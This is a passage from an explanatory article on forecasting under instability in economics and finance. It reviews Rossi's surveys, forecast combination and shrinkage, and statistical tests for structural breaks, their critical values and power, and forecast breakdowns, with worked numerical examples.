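A predictor can fail without a structural break if it never worked. It may have looked good only because of data mining, which Rossi calls data snooping. Rossi borrows an example from Halbert White, in which a swindler sends a free stock-market newsletter telling half the readers that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each later issue goes only to the readers who received the correct forecast the week before. Starting with 10,240 people, the swindler has ten left after ten weeks, all of whom have seen ten correct forecasts.

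Researchers can produce the same effect by accident. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (2001) examined calendar effects, such as supposedly higher stock returns on certain days. After allowing for the number of patterns people had searched, they found no predictability.

Data snooping is a plausible reason why published predictors later fail. It is a weaker explanation for the instability that Stock and Watson found in macroeconomic data, because they tested every pair of series instead of only those that had forecast well. If the predictors had never mattered and the targets' own behaviour had been stable, the tests would have rejected stability about 10 percent of the time.

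A predictor may also stop working once people start to use it. If investors learn that a signal precedes a rise in stock prices, they will buy when they see it, and prices will rise at once instead of later. Allan Timmermann argued in 2008 that successful forecasting methods spread quickly and destroy the pattern they exploit. He expected only "pockets in time where there is modest evidence of local predictability", as Rossi quotes him, with periods in which no method works.

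Sullivan, Timmermann and White found in 1999 that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication. This fits Timmermann's argument, but we would also expect it if the rules had been flukes. Older data could help separate the two explanations because a real pattern that traders later competed away, unlike a fluke, should also appear in data from before the sample in which researchers discovered it.

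A central bank can remove predictable changes in inflation, although traders cannot compete them away. Rossi cites McLeay and Tenreyro (2019) on this point. If the central bank offsets every rise in inflation that it can foresee, only unforeseeable changes remain in the data. Unemployment may then stop predicting inflation even though it affects inflation as before. A forecaster who saw the estimated coefficient on unemployment fall towards zero could easily mistake a change in policy for a change in how firms set prices.

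### The three reviews

Rossi has written three broad reviews of forecasting under instability, one of them with Raffaella Giacomini. Rossi (2013), in *Advances in Forecasting Under Instability*, starts from two problems that Stock and Watson had found. Many predictors work only sporadically, and a good fit within the sample does not ensure good forecasts. The chapter covers how to tell whether a predictor helps, how to choose the best model, and how to improve one that forecasts poorly. Simple averages of many forecasts typically did best in a comparison of methods for forecasting US inflation and output growth.

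Giacomini and Rossi's 2014 review focuses on which methods work in practice and adds structural models and forecasts of whole probability distributions. The 2021 survey covers many of the same topics for a wider audience. It has more on machine learning and includes Rossi's argument for evaluating forecasts instead of testing parameters.

| | 2014 review | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Some support for drifting coefficients, little for testing for a break and then modelling it | Choose the data and their weights by forecast accuracy, not by fit |
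| Combining forecasts | Improves forecasts time and again | Among the most consistent methods |
| Large data sets | Factor models may do well for real activity, less so for inflation | Bayesian shrinkage is also among the most consistent methods |
| Forecast uncertainty | Let the noise variance change over time | The same, with a warning about how researchers have compared methods |

The advice on estimation changed the most. In 2014, Giacomini and Rossi explained that finding a break and modelling it works badly because the estimated date may be wrong and there are few observations for estimating the new coefficients. They saw more promise in models with drifting coefficients. By 2021, Rossi gave less weight to all models that researchers choose for their fit to past data, including those with drifting coefficients. Rossi preferred methods that aim directly at a low MSFE, such as choosing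 the estimation window based on how well it has forecast recently. A forecaster who cannot decide on a window can average the forecasts from many windows, which has performed well in practice.

#### Why averages do well

The advice to combine forecasts has changed the least. Stock and Watson had already found in 2003 that the median of many single-predictor forecasts avoided the worst instability.

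Averaging helps partly because it dilutes the bias of any single forecast. Suppose a forecaster averages ten unbiased forecasts. If a break makes one predictor stop working and its forecast becomes biased by 3, the average has a bias of only 0.3, so the squared bias is 0.09 instead of 9. But if the break shifts the target and biases all ten forecasts by 3, the average is also biased by 3. Averaging therefore doesn't protect against a location shift that every model misses, which is the greater danger when there are no post-break observations.

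Giacomini and Rossi say that nobody has settled why combination works. It may guard against instability, correct for badly specified models, or bring together more information.

#### Large data sets

If the best predictor keeps changing, a forecaster might include all the candidates at once. The difficulty is that least squares estimates many coefficients imprecisely. A factor model deals with this by condensing the predictors into a few summary variables. Shrinkage keeps all the predictors but pulls their coefficients towards zero. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the coefficients $\beta_i$ that minimise

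$$\sum_t \Big(y_{t+1} - \sum_i \beta_i x_{i,t}\Big)^2 + \gamma \sum_i \beta_i^2.$$

A larger $\gamma$ penalizes large coefficients more heavily, which adds bias and reduces variance. The forecaster tries to choose a $\gamma$ that lowers the MSFE. Bayesian shrinkage has a similar effect because it starts from a prior belief that most coefficients are small.

Large models may also remove some apparent breaks. Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo (2013) found that their regressions needed far fewer predictors when they allowed for breaks. Rossi takes this to mean that a large model can partly substitute for changing coefficients, and that a small model's coefficients may seem to change because it omits a relevant variable. This happened with the UK money-demand model that omitted the interest rate on checking accounts.

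Shrinkage is better supported by its practical record than by theory. Rossi notes that much of the theory assumes independent observations, an assumption that economic time series violate, and that little is known about how shrinkage methods behave when relations change.

#### News that a model cannot use

The 2014 review also recommends survey forecasts, partly because people can react to an announcement before any new data arrive. On August 9, 2011, the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until at least mid-2013. Professional forecasters promptly stopped predicting a rise in the three-month rate. A popular statistical model of interest rates kept predicting a rise that did not happen.

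Altavilla, Giacomini and Ragusa (2013) developed a way to feed such a survey forecast into a model. Let $\hat\mu_1$ be the model's forecast of the three-month rate, $s$ the survey forecast, and $\hat\mu_2$ the model's forecast of a longer-term rate. The method replaces $\hat\mu_1$ with $s$ and changes the other forecast to

$$\tilde\mu_2 = \hat\mu_2 + \frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}\,(s-\hat\mu_1),$$

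where $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the three-month rate in the model's forecast distribution and $\sigma_{12}$ is its covariance with the longer-term rate. If their ratio is 0.8 and the survey forecast is half a point below the model's, the forecast of the longer-term rate falls by 0.4 points.

Between 2000 and 2013, adjusting the interest-rate model with survey forecasts typically improved its accuracy by about 30 percent, and at best by 52 percent. Only the survey forecast of the three-month rate was worth including. The adjustment assumes that short and long rates move together as they did in the past, a relationship that a break could change.

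This example is unusually easy because the Federal Reserve largely controls short-term rates and had announced its plans. Professional forecasters also had plenty of news in 2008, but nobody had announced how far output would fall, and they underestimated the decline.

#### Structural models

Giacomini and Rossi find little evidence that the best-known model built on economic theory, by Smets and Wouters, is more stable than models not built on theory. Its forecasts became less accurate in the years after its publication in 2007. Some economists had hoped that theory-based models would be more stable because they describe how households and firms make decisions.

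They also show that using data from after the forecast date can easily make a model look more accurate than it is. A structural model forecast significantly better than a statistical one from the early 1990s on when they removed the trend using the whole sample, but the statistical model did better when they used only the data available at each forecast origin.

#### Forecast uncertainty

A forecaster who cannot predict a break may still be able to give a realistic range of outcomes. The Federal Reserve, for example, bases its published ranges on the size of forecast errors over the previous twenty years. Because each year counts equally, the ranges widen or narrow only slowly when the economy becomes more or less volatile.

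Both later reviews recommend models with stochastic volatility, in which the noise variance changes from period to period. Clark (2011) found that these gave more accurate probability forecasts than models with a constant variance. Equal-weight averages of several models' probability distributions have also done well for macroeconomic data. But Rossi warns that most of these comparisons used tests that are unreliable when performance changes over time.

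Stochastic volatility models still raise their volatility estimates only after a rise has begun and produced large errors. The professional panel's probability forecasts of growth usually covered the outcome in normal times but were too optimistic in both the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions. Rossi's test rejected the hypothesis that the panel's stated probabilities matched the outcomes, and dated the instability to the first quarter of 2008, in the middle of the crisis.

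## Testing a predictive regression for breaks

Stock and Watson's high rejection rates came from in-sample tests, whose null hypothesis is that a model's coefficients were the same throughout the historical record. The choice of test depends mainly on whether the forecaster knows the date of the possible break, whether there may have been more than one break, and how recent the last one is. A rejection doesn't show whether a break matters for forecasting because, as Rossi argues, coefficients can change without making forecasts less accurate.

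### A break at a known date

The Chow test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, is for a forecaster who has a date in mind for reasons outside the data, such as the day a law took effect. The null hypothesis is that the coefficients are the same before and after that date. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, sets out the steps. The forecaster fits the regression to all $T$ observations, then separately to the observations before and after the date, and compares the sums of squared residuals (SSR):

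$$F = \frac{(\text{SSR}_{\text{all}} - \text{SSR}_{\text{before}} - \text{SSR}_{\text{after}})/k}{(\text{SSR}_{\text{before}} + \text{SSR}_{\text{after}})/(T-2k)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of coefficients. Two separate regressions always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain. If nothing has changed, $k$ times $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom in large samples. With one coefficient, a test at the 5 percent level rejects stability when the statistic exceeds 3.84.

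With a single slope, the statistic is nearly the same as the Wald statistic, which is the squared difference between the two estimated slopes divided by the variance of that difference. Suppose the predictor has mean zero, the predictor and the noise both have variance 1, and the slope changes by 0.3 halfway through 200 observations. A slope of 0.3 explains about 8 percent of the outcome's variance, so this change could turn a useful predictor into a useless one. Each estimated slope has a variance of about 1/100. If the estimates differ by exactly 0.3, the Wald statistic is

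$$W = \frac{0.3^2}{1/100 + 1/100} = \frac{0.09}{0.02} = 4.5.$$

This exceeds 3.84, but the estimated difference varies from sample to sample, so the test would detect the break only about 56 percent of the time.

The test also loses power if the assumed break date is wrong. Zivot simulated 200 observations in which the slope jumped from 1 to 3 at the midpoint, a large change relative to the noise standard deviation of 0.5. The $F$ statistic was 374 at the true date, but only 11 for a split after the first quarter of the sample and 18 for one after three quarters.

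### A break at an unknown date

Forecasters who don't know the break date can compute the Chow statistic at every possible date and take the largest value. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but nobody knew the right critical values for a general regression until Donald Andrews derived them in 1993. Economists call this test the Quandt likelihood ratio test, the Quandt–Andrews test or the sup-F test. The null hypothesis is still that the coefficients never changed, and the alternative is that they changed once, at an unknown date.

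The search has to leave out dates near either end of the sample, where one of the two regressions would have too few observations. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle* command repeats Andrews's advice to leave out 15 percent at each end if the researcher has no better information.

Searching over possible break dates raises the critical value because a large statistic is more likely to arise by chance when more dates are tested. A forecaster who ran ten independent tests of stable relations at the 5 percent level would get at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. Chow statistics at neighbouring dates are strongly correlated because they split the data in almost the same way, but those at distant dates are only weakly related.

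Andrews worked out the combined effect by describing how the statistic varies with the date in a large sample. If $r$ is the share of observations before the candidate date, the statistic for one coefficient behaves like

$$\frac{B(r)^2}{r(1-r)},$$

where $B$ is a Brownian bridge, a continuous random path that starts and ends at zero. At any one $r$, this has the usual chi-squared distribution. The critical value for the search is the level that the highest point of the whole path exceeds only 5 percent of the time.

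Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a correction to the 1993 article, gives simulated critical values for searches of different widths. For one coefficient they are:

| Dates searched | 5% critical value |
|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 |
| Middle 20% of the sample | 6.40 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 |
| Middle 70% (15% trimming) | 8.68 |
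| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

The first value should be 3.84, so the simulation is slightly inaccurate. The 1993 article had given 8.85 for 15 percent trimming. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated the value numerically and got 8.86. They attribute the error in the simulated tables partly to replacing a continuous path with a finite grid, which can miss the highest point, and partly to too few simulations.

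The threshold of 8.86 is about what 18 independent tests would require. A forecaster who searched the middle 70 percent of the sample and used 3.84 instead would find a break in a stable relation roughly 40 percent of the time. Anyone who picks a date by looking at a plot and then runs an ordinary Chow test on it has the same problem.

The higher threshold makes real breaks harder to find. In the example with a slope change of 0.3 at the midpoint, the statistic at the true date would exceed the threshold of 8.86 only about 20 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a threshold of 3.84. The search would detect a break somewhat more often than 20 percent of the time, because the statistic may also exceed the threshold at another date.

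#### Averages over dates

The sup-F test uses only the highest value, so it ignores how high the statistic is at other dates. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derived tests that combine the statistics from all dates and maximise a weighted average of power over possible breaks. With $N$ candidate dates, their two best-known statistics are

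$$\text{Ave} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s kF(s), \qquad \text{Exp} = \ln\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_s e^{\,kF(s)/2}\Big].$$

The first is a plain average, while the second gives far more weight to dates with high statistics, so it is closer to the sup-F test. Each needs its own critical values. Zivot notes that these tests can have more power than the sup-F test but don't indicate when the break happened, whereas the date with the highest $F$ is a natural estimate of the break date.

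### Several breaks

A test for a single break can miss two breaks that offset each other. Suppose the slope is 0 for 50 observations, 0.3 for the next 100, and 0 again for the last 50. Splitting the sample after observation 50 compares a slope of 0 with an average slope of 0.2, and the Wald statistic is only about 1.5. Splitting it at the midpoint gives a statistic of zero. A test that allows for both breaks would give about 4.5, although it has a higher critical value.

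In articles from 1998 and 2003, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for detecting several breaks. The forecaster first sets a maximum number of breaks and a minimum distance between them. For each number of breaks up to that maximum, a computer finds the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals across all segments. The search is feasible even for many breaks because 200 observations contain only 20,100 possible segments, and the algorithm can reuse the result for each one.

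Bai and Perron offer two ways to test:

- The UDmax test has a null hypothesis of no breaks and an alternative of any number up to the maximum. It computes a sup-F statistic for each number of breaks and takes the largest.
- The sequential test compares $\ell$ breaks with $\ell+1$. It searches for one more break within each of the existing segments and takes the largest statistic. The forecaster keeps adding breaks until the test no longer rejects.

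Paye and Timmermann applied this approach to monthly stock returns in ten OECD countries and found instability in the vast majority of them. In their simulations, Bai and Perron's method performed better than the alternatives they tried. But the simulated predictors reverted quickly to their average, unlike many real predictors of stock returns.

### Gradual drift

Jukka Nyblom's 1989 test, one of those Stock and Watson ran, compares the null hypothesis that the coefficients are constant with the alternative that they follow a random walk.

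The forecaster fits the regression once to the whole sample and multiplies each residual $\hat u_t$ by that period's predictor. Least squares makes these products sum to zero over the whole sample. If the slope is constant, their running total $S_t$ stays fairly close to zero along the way. If the true slope is below the estimate early on and above it later, a positive predictor tends to come with negative residuals at first and positive ones afterwards, so the running total moves far from zero before it returns. For one coefficient, the statistic is

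$$L = \frac{1}{T\,\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{S_t^2}{\overline{x^2}},$$

with an extra factor of $1/T$ if $S_t$ is a plain sum. Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the residual variance and $\overline{x^2}$ the average squared predictor. Bruce Hansen later adapted the test to individual coefficients and to the noise variance. For a single parameter, the 5 percent critical value is 0.470.

The older CUSUM test adds up the forecast errors without multiplying them by the predictor. Zivot describes it as essentially a test of the intercept. If the predictor averages zero, a change in the slope produces errors of both signs, which cancel in the sum. This could be another reason Stock and Watson found low CUSUM rejection rates.

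Tests for drift also detect abrupt breaks, and vice versa. Georgiev, Harvey and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for parameter instability in predictive regression models*, compared versions of the Nyblom test, which is meant for drift, and the sup-F test, which is meant for abrupt breaks. They used simulated samples of 100 observations and a 10 percent significance level. When the slope followed a random walk, both tests detected the change in about 77 percent of samples. When the slope jumped by 0.15 at the midpoint, the Nyblom test detected it in 64 percent of samples and the sup-F test in only 53 percent. The comparison slightly favours the Nyblom test because it also gave more false alarms, in 10.1 percent of stable samples against 8.5 percent for sup-F.

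Testing the wrong coefficient reduced power more than testing for the wrong kind of change. A Nyblom test of the intercept alone detected the same slope break in only 25 percent of samples.

In 2006, Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed another test, known as qLL. Its null hypothesis is also constant coefficients, but the alternative covers many kinds of lasting change, including drift and one or more breaks. They showed that for small changes the exact pattern hardly affects which test is best, so the forecaster doesn't need to specify it. The procedure again starts from the products of residuals and predictors, then measures how much better a slowly moving average fits them than a constant zero does. Perron and Yamamoto found that qLL has more power than the sup-F type of test against very small breaks, but less against larger ones, which matter more to forecasters.

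### A break near the end of the sample

A forecaster cares most about recent breaks, and these are the hardest to detect. Suppose that the slope again changes by 0.3 in a sample of 200, but with 190 observations before the break and only 10 after. The Wald statistic at the true date falls from 4.5 to

$$W = \frac{0.09}{1/190 + 1/10} \approx 0.86.$$

The 190 old observations give a precise estimate of the old slope, but this hardly helps the test, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new slope. The next table shows what happens as new observations are added to these 190. The last column gives the chance that the statistic at the true break date exceeds the threshold used when the date is unknown.

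| Observations after the break | Wald statistic | Chance of detection, date known | Chance of exceeding 8.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 15% | Date not searched |
| 25 | 1.99 | 29% | Date not searched |
| 50 | 3.56 | 47% | 14% |
| 100 | 5.90 | 68% | 29% |
| 200 | 8.77 | 84% | 49% |

With monthly data, 200 observations cover almost 17 years. In the first two rows, trimming excludes the true break date from the search. With 10 new observations and 15 percent trimming, the latest date searched leaves 30 observations after it, 20 of them from the old process. The Wald statistic at that date is only about 0.26.

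Forecasters can therefore learn little from a standard test that finds no recent break. In this example, a test with a known break date and 10 observations after the break would miss it 85 percent of the time.

Chow's 1960 article also has a test for very short post-break samples, even a single observation. The forecaster estimates the model on the earlier data, forecasts the remaining observations, and checks whether the forecast errors are larger than noise and estimation error would explain. But Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, points out that the test is valid only if the regression errors are independent and normally distributed with a constant variance, and the predictors are strictly exogenous, meaning unrelated to the errors at every date. A regression on the target's own past values violates the last condition.

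Andrews's alternative uses the past to establish what is normal. The null hypothesis is that the coefficients are constant throughout, and the alternative is that they differ in the last $m$ observations. The steps are:

1. Compute a statistic from the last $m$ residuals. With uncorrelated errors and $m=1$, this is just the squared residual. When $m$ exceeds the number of coefficients, it measures how much of the residuals a change in the coefficients could explain.
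2. Compute the same statistic for every earlier run of $m$ consecutive observations, leaving out part of each run when estimating the coefficients.
3. Reject stability at the 5 percent level if the latest statistic is larger than 95 percent of the earlier ones.

With 190 old observations and 10 new ones, there are 181 earlier runs, and the latest statistic must rank above all but about nine of them. The errors need not be normal or independent, but the past runs have to represent what would happen without a break. The working-paper version, *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (2002), requires the data to be stationary under the null hypothesis, meaning that their statistical behaviour does not change over time. A recent rise in the noise variance could therefore look like a break in the coefficients.

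The method gives the right rate of false alarms, but its power to detect a break still depends on how much information the new data contain. After one new observation, a slope change of 0.3 raises the chance of rejection only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. A location shift of three noise standard deviations raises it to about 85 percent, but so would a one-period outlier of the same size.

### Persistent predictors and changing variance

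The standard critical values require stationary predictors. Many financial predictors are highly persistent, meaning they return to their average very slowly or not at all. For example, the dividend yield, the ratio of dividends to stock prices, can stay above its historical average for years. An autoregression for such a predictor has a slope close to one.

At any single date, the Chow statistic can still have its usual distribution in large samples if the regression accounts for correlated shocks. But Georgiev and colleagues show that the distribution of the highest statistic across all the dates searched depends on how persistent the predictor is. Persistence affects how closely the statistics at different dates move together, and therefore how likely the search is to find a high one. The forecaster can't look up a critical value for the predictor's persistence, because even a large sample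 doesn't give a precise enough estimate of that persistence.

Correlated shocks make the problem worse. When stock prices rise, the current return goes up and the dividend yield goes down, so shocks to the two are negatively correlated. *Predictability Tests Robust against Parameter Instability* (2023) cites evidence that when predictors are persistent and the shocks are highly correlated, both the sup-F and UDmax tests can falsely reject stability far too often. In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan studied tests for breaks at unknown dates in autoregressions and found "extremely large" distortions at high persistence, especially in tests of the intercept.

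A third difficulty is that the variance may change. If the noise becomes four times as large halfway through the sample, the running totals and slope estimates in the second half vary much more than standard theory allows. A forecaster can adjust the Chow statistic at each date for uneven noise, but Georgiev and colleagues note that the distribution of the largest of these statistics still depends on how the variance changed.

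A break in the predictor alone can also mislead the tests. Bruce Hansen showed in *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models* (2000) that the critical values of the sup-F, Exp, Ave and Nyblom tests all change if the predictor's distribution shifts. A test with standard critical values might therefore reject stability because interest rates became more volatile, even if their relation to growth stayed the same.

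#### The fixed-regressor bootstrap

Hansen's remedy was to simulate critical values for the data at hand with a bootstrap, which creates artificial samples from the observed one. His version keeps the predictor unchanged in every sample. The working paper, *Testing for structural change in conditional models* (1998), covers predictors with shifts and trends, past values of the target used as predictors, and noise whose variance changes.

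Georgiev and colleagues adapted the method to persistent predictors with correlated shocks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Regress the outcome on the previous period's predictor and on the current change in the predictor, and keep the residuals. The current change removes the correlated part of the shock. It is only for the test, since a forecaster would not know it in time.
2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The results are artificial outcomes that have no relation to the predictor, and therefore no break.
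3. Compute the test statistic from the artificial outcomes and the actual predictor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of artificial statistics that exceed the real one.

Each artificial sample uses the same predictor values as the real data, so it keeps their persistence and shifts, and its noise is large in the periods when the real residuals were large. The critical value therefore reflects these features without a separate estimate of each. Estima, which makes the econometrics program RATS, cautions that the method is for judging test statistics, not for finding the full distribution of the estimated coefficients.

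Georgiev and colleagues also found an error in Hansen's proof. Hansen had claimed that in large samples the bootstrap reproduces the distribution of the test statistic averaged over all the paths the predictor might have taken. Georgiev and colleagues showed that when the predictor is persistent, the bootstrap distribution still depends on the path the predictor actually took, even in large samples. The test statistic has the same distribution conditional on that path, so the p-values are still valid.

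In the simulations, the predictor had an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, and its shocks had a correlation of −0.8 with shocks to the outcome. The table shows how often the bootstrap tests of the slope rejected stability at the 10 percent level, with 100 observations and a slope change of 0.15. The changes in volatility affected both sets of shocks.

| Simulated data | Nyblom | Sup-F |
|---|---|---|
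| No break | 10% | 9% |
| Break at the midpoint | 64% | 53% |
| Break after three quarters of the sample | 47% | 44% |
| Break at the midpoint, volatility quadruples at the same time | 17% | 15% |
| Break after three quarters, volatility falls by three quarters at the midpoint | 13% | 11% |

When the volatility changed but the coefficients did not, the tests rejected about 8 to 14 percent of the time, so the bootstrap mostly controlled false alarms. But it could not preserve power under the volatility change in the last row, where the tests rejected hardly more often with a break in the coefficients than without one.

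#### Stock returns as an example

Georgiev and colleagues then tested annual US stock returns from 1926 to 2015. With the dividend yield as the predictor, the Nyblom test rejected a constant slope (p = 0.02), but the sup-F test did not (p = 0.27).

Their sup-F test of the intercept and slope together shows how much the bootstrap can matter. The statistic was 17.5, which exceeds the 1 percent critical value for two coefficients in Andrews's table (between 15.6 and 16.6, depending on the trimming). A researcher using the table would have rejected the hypothesis of no break at the 1 percent level, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.15, too high to reject it even at the 10 percent level.

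Some of the remaining instability may come from a missing predictor. When the researchers added the return on long-term government bonds to the dividend-yield regression, most of the evidence of instability disappeared in data up to 2007, but some remained in the full sample. They also found no instability when they added the ratio of dividends to earnings, but that ratio showed no sign of predicting returns, so they suspect that adding it only reduced the tests' power.

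#### Newer tests

Other researchers have designed tests that do not need a bootstrap. *Testing for Parameter Instability and Structural Change in Persistent Predictive Regressions* presents tests for one or more breaks. The tests use an estimator based on cycles of different lengths in the data. They allow for several kinds of persistence but have the same large-sample distributions as the standard tests, so researchers can use existing critical values.

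*Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) extends break testing to quantile regressions, which predict a point in the outcome's distribution, such as the median or the cutoff for the worst 5 percent, instead of its mean. CoVaR measures how severe losses could be in one part of the financial system when another is in distress. On US equity-premium data, an earlier test by Zhongjun Qu rejected stability much more often than the paper's new test. Their results were closer for inflation and stock-market variance, which are less persistent, so many of the extra rejections were probably false alarms. The new test still found instability for several predictors, particularly ratios of stock prices to measures of value.

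### Testing for predictability at any time

A researcher may want to know whether a predictor has ever been useful. An ordinary slope test uses the average slope over the whole sample, so it can miss a predictor whose effect changed sign. A break test cannot detect a predictor with a constant effect. In 2005, Rossi published tests of the joint null hypothesis that the slope was zero in every period.

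At each candidate date, the researcher estimates the slopes before and after and tests whether both are zero. The final statistic is the highest value over all dates or one of the averages that Andrews and Ploberger proposed. If the predictor and noise have variance 1, the joint statistic at a given date splits into two parts:

$$n\,b_1^2 + m\,b_2^2 = (n+m)\,\bar b^2 + \frac{nm}{n+m}\,(b_2-b_1)^2.$$

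Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the slopes before and after, $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of observations, and $\bar b$ is the average slope over the sample. The first part is the ordinary test of the slope and the second is the test for a break. With 100 observations on each side:

| Slope before and after | Ordinary test | Break test | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
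| 0 and 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 5% critical value, date known | 3.84 | 3.84 | 5.99 |

The joint test detects all three patterns. The gain relative to its critical value is largest for the last one, where each separate test finds only weak evidence. Searching over dates again requires a higher critical value, so the joint test is less powerful than the ordinary one if the slope is constant.

The dividend yield may be a real example of a changing effect. Georgiev and colleagues found no evidence that it predicted stock returns over the full sample (p = 0.46), but they rejected a constant slope. A slope that was always zero would be constant, so the rejection suggests that the dividend yield predicted returns at some point. The evidence is inconclusive because their slope test also tends to reject when only the intercept changes, and they rejected a constant intercept too.

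The joint test can reject even if the predictor worked only in the past, for example in the 1970s, so a rejection does not mean that the predictor would help a forecaster today.

### Dating a break

The usual estimate of a break's date is the date that minimises the total sum of squared residuals from the separate regressions before and after it. The Chow statistic is also highest at that date.

Jushan Bai derived an approximate confidence interval for this date in 1997. For a change of $\delta$ in one slope, the 95 percent interval extends about

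$$\frac{11\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2\sigma_x^2}$$

observations on each side, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\sigma_x^2$ the predictor's variance. With both variances equal to 1, a slope change of 1 gives an interval of about 11 observations on each side. A change of 0.3 gives 122, which in the sample of 200 would include every date if the estimate were at the midpoint. The test can reject stability in that example and still say almost nothing about when the relation changed.

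The formula does not contain the sample size. Data from long before or long after the break improve the estimates of the two slopes, but only observations near the break help locate it.

Elliott and Müller showed in 2007 that when a break is of moderate size, conventional 95 percent confidence intervals for its date are too narrow and contain the true date much less than 95 percent of the time. They instead test each possible date and keep the dates that the test does not reject, which usually gives a wider set. *Break-Point Date Estimation for Nonstationary Autoregressive and Predictive Regression Models* (2023) develops the theory of estimating break dates when predictors are persistent. It stresses that accurate dates matter because researchers use predictive regressions to find short periods in which returns are predictable.

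Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, tested US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing for a break and estimated its date. He found strong evidence of a break but could only narrow the date to between 1992 and 1996.

An estimated date can also be meaningless. In one of Zivot's simulations, the slope followed a random walk, with no abrupt break. The sup-F statistic was 113, far above any critical value, and the F-statistic peaked at observation 77. A forecaster who treated that as the date of a single break and dropped the data up to it would have estimated one slope from observations 78 to 200, although the slope changed in every period.

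## Testing forecast performance and watching for breaks in real time

In-sample tests check for changes in a model's coefficients. A forecaster who accepts Rossi's case for judging performance can instead test the forecast errors, either in a finished record of forecasts or as each new error arrives.

### Has a model become less accurate?

In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) define a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than in-sample performance. They published the test in a journal in 2009. It has three steps:

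1. Estimate the model on $R$ observations, forecast $h$ periods ahead, and record the loss $L_{t+h}$, usually the squared forecast error. Repeat this from later dates until there are $P$ forecasts.
2. From each loss, subtract $\bar L_t$, the average loss of the same fitted model within its estimation window. The difference is the surprise loss.
3. Average the surprise losses and divide by their standard error.

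$$SL_{t+h} = L_{t+h} - \bar L_t, \qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{P}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma}$$

The null hypothesis is that the surprise losses average zero. In large samples the statistic has a standard normal distribution, so a one-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects when it exceeds 1.645.

The standard error depends on how the forecaster chooses the estimation window. If the losses behave the same way throughout, $\hat\sigma^2$ is their long-run variance, which allows for correlation over time, multiplied by a factor:

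| Estimation window | Factor | Factor when $P=R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (always the first $R$ observations) | $1+P/R$ | 2 |
| Rolling (the latest $R$ observations) | $1-\frac{1}{3}(P/R)^2$ if $P<R$, otherwise $\frac{2}{3}R/P$ | 2/3 |
| Recursive (all data so far) | 1 | 1 |

The factor is largest for a fixed window because the forecaster subtracts the same in-sample average from every loss, so sampling error in that average does not cancel out.

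Surprise losses tend to be positive even when nothing has changed, because least squares chooses coefficients to fit the in-sample data. With $k$ coefficients, this raises the average surprise loss by about $2k\sigma^2/R$. In simulations with a rolling window of 50 observations and 150 forecasts, the uncorrected test falsely indicated a breakdown 49 percent of the time. Subtracting the estimated effect of overfitting cut the rate to 7 percent.

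A test based on squared errors also detects small breaks poorly. In the mean-shift example with $R=P=100$, a fixed window and a shift of half a noise standard deviation at the start of the forecasts, the MSFE rises by about 25 percent, but the statistic averages only about 1. Testing the average error instead would give a statistic of about 3.5. The squared-error test works better when the noise variance rises, because the average error then stays at zero.

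The breakdown test also tolerates changes in the predictor. Giacomini and Rossi simulated an inflation equation with constant coefficients and used the actual history of US unemployment as the predictor. The Elliott–Müller test of the coefficients wrongly rejected stability every time. With at least 100 observations in the estimation window, the breakdown test falsely rejected in 3 to 12 percent of samples.

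#### Inflation forecasts from the Phillips curve

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to forecasts of US inflation from unemployment and past inflation. Using the data available to policymakers at the time, from 1978 to 2001, they found a breakdown in the twelve-month forecasts, with p-values of 0.002 or less for every choice of lags. For three-month forecasts, four of the five p-values were above 0.4.

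The pattern differed in revised data from 1948 to 2004, where the one-month forecasts broke down (p-values between 0.004 and 0.039) but the three- and twelve-month forecasts did not. The two exercises also used different periods and estimation windows, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of data revisions.

They then regressed the surprise losses on possible causes. At the twelve-month horizon, losses were larger when inflation had been less volatile over the previous twenty years. This may be because a calm past makes the in-sample errors small, so later errors exceed them more easily. The fitted surprise losses indicated a breakdown while Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, from 1979 to 1987, but not under Alan Greenspan. The journal version (Giacomini and Rossi, 2009) also links the breakdown to inflation volatility and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set policy.

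A test that detects a forecast breakdown does not show whether the coefficients changed or the noise variance rose. If only the variance rose, the model can be kept, with wider forecast intervals.

#### The choice of split date

Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, point out that with a fixed window, the breakdown test is equivalent to testing for a change in average loss at a known date, the one that separates the estimation sample from the forecasts. The test loses power if accuracy changed at another date. In some of their simulations, it even became less likely to detect a break as the break grew.

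This can happen when the model includes the target's past value and an earlier shift in the mean has pushed the estimated slope on that value towards one. The model then forecasts roughly no change from the last value, so a later shift produces one very large error instead of a long run of moderate ones, and the average loss barely changes.

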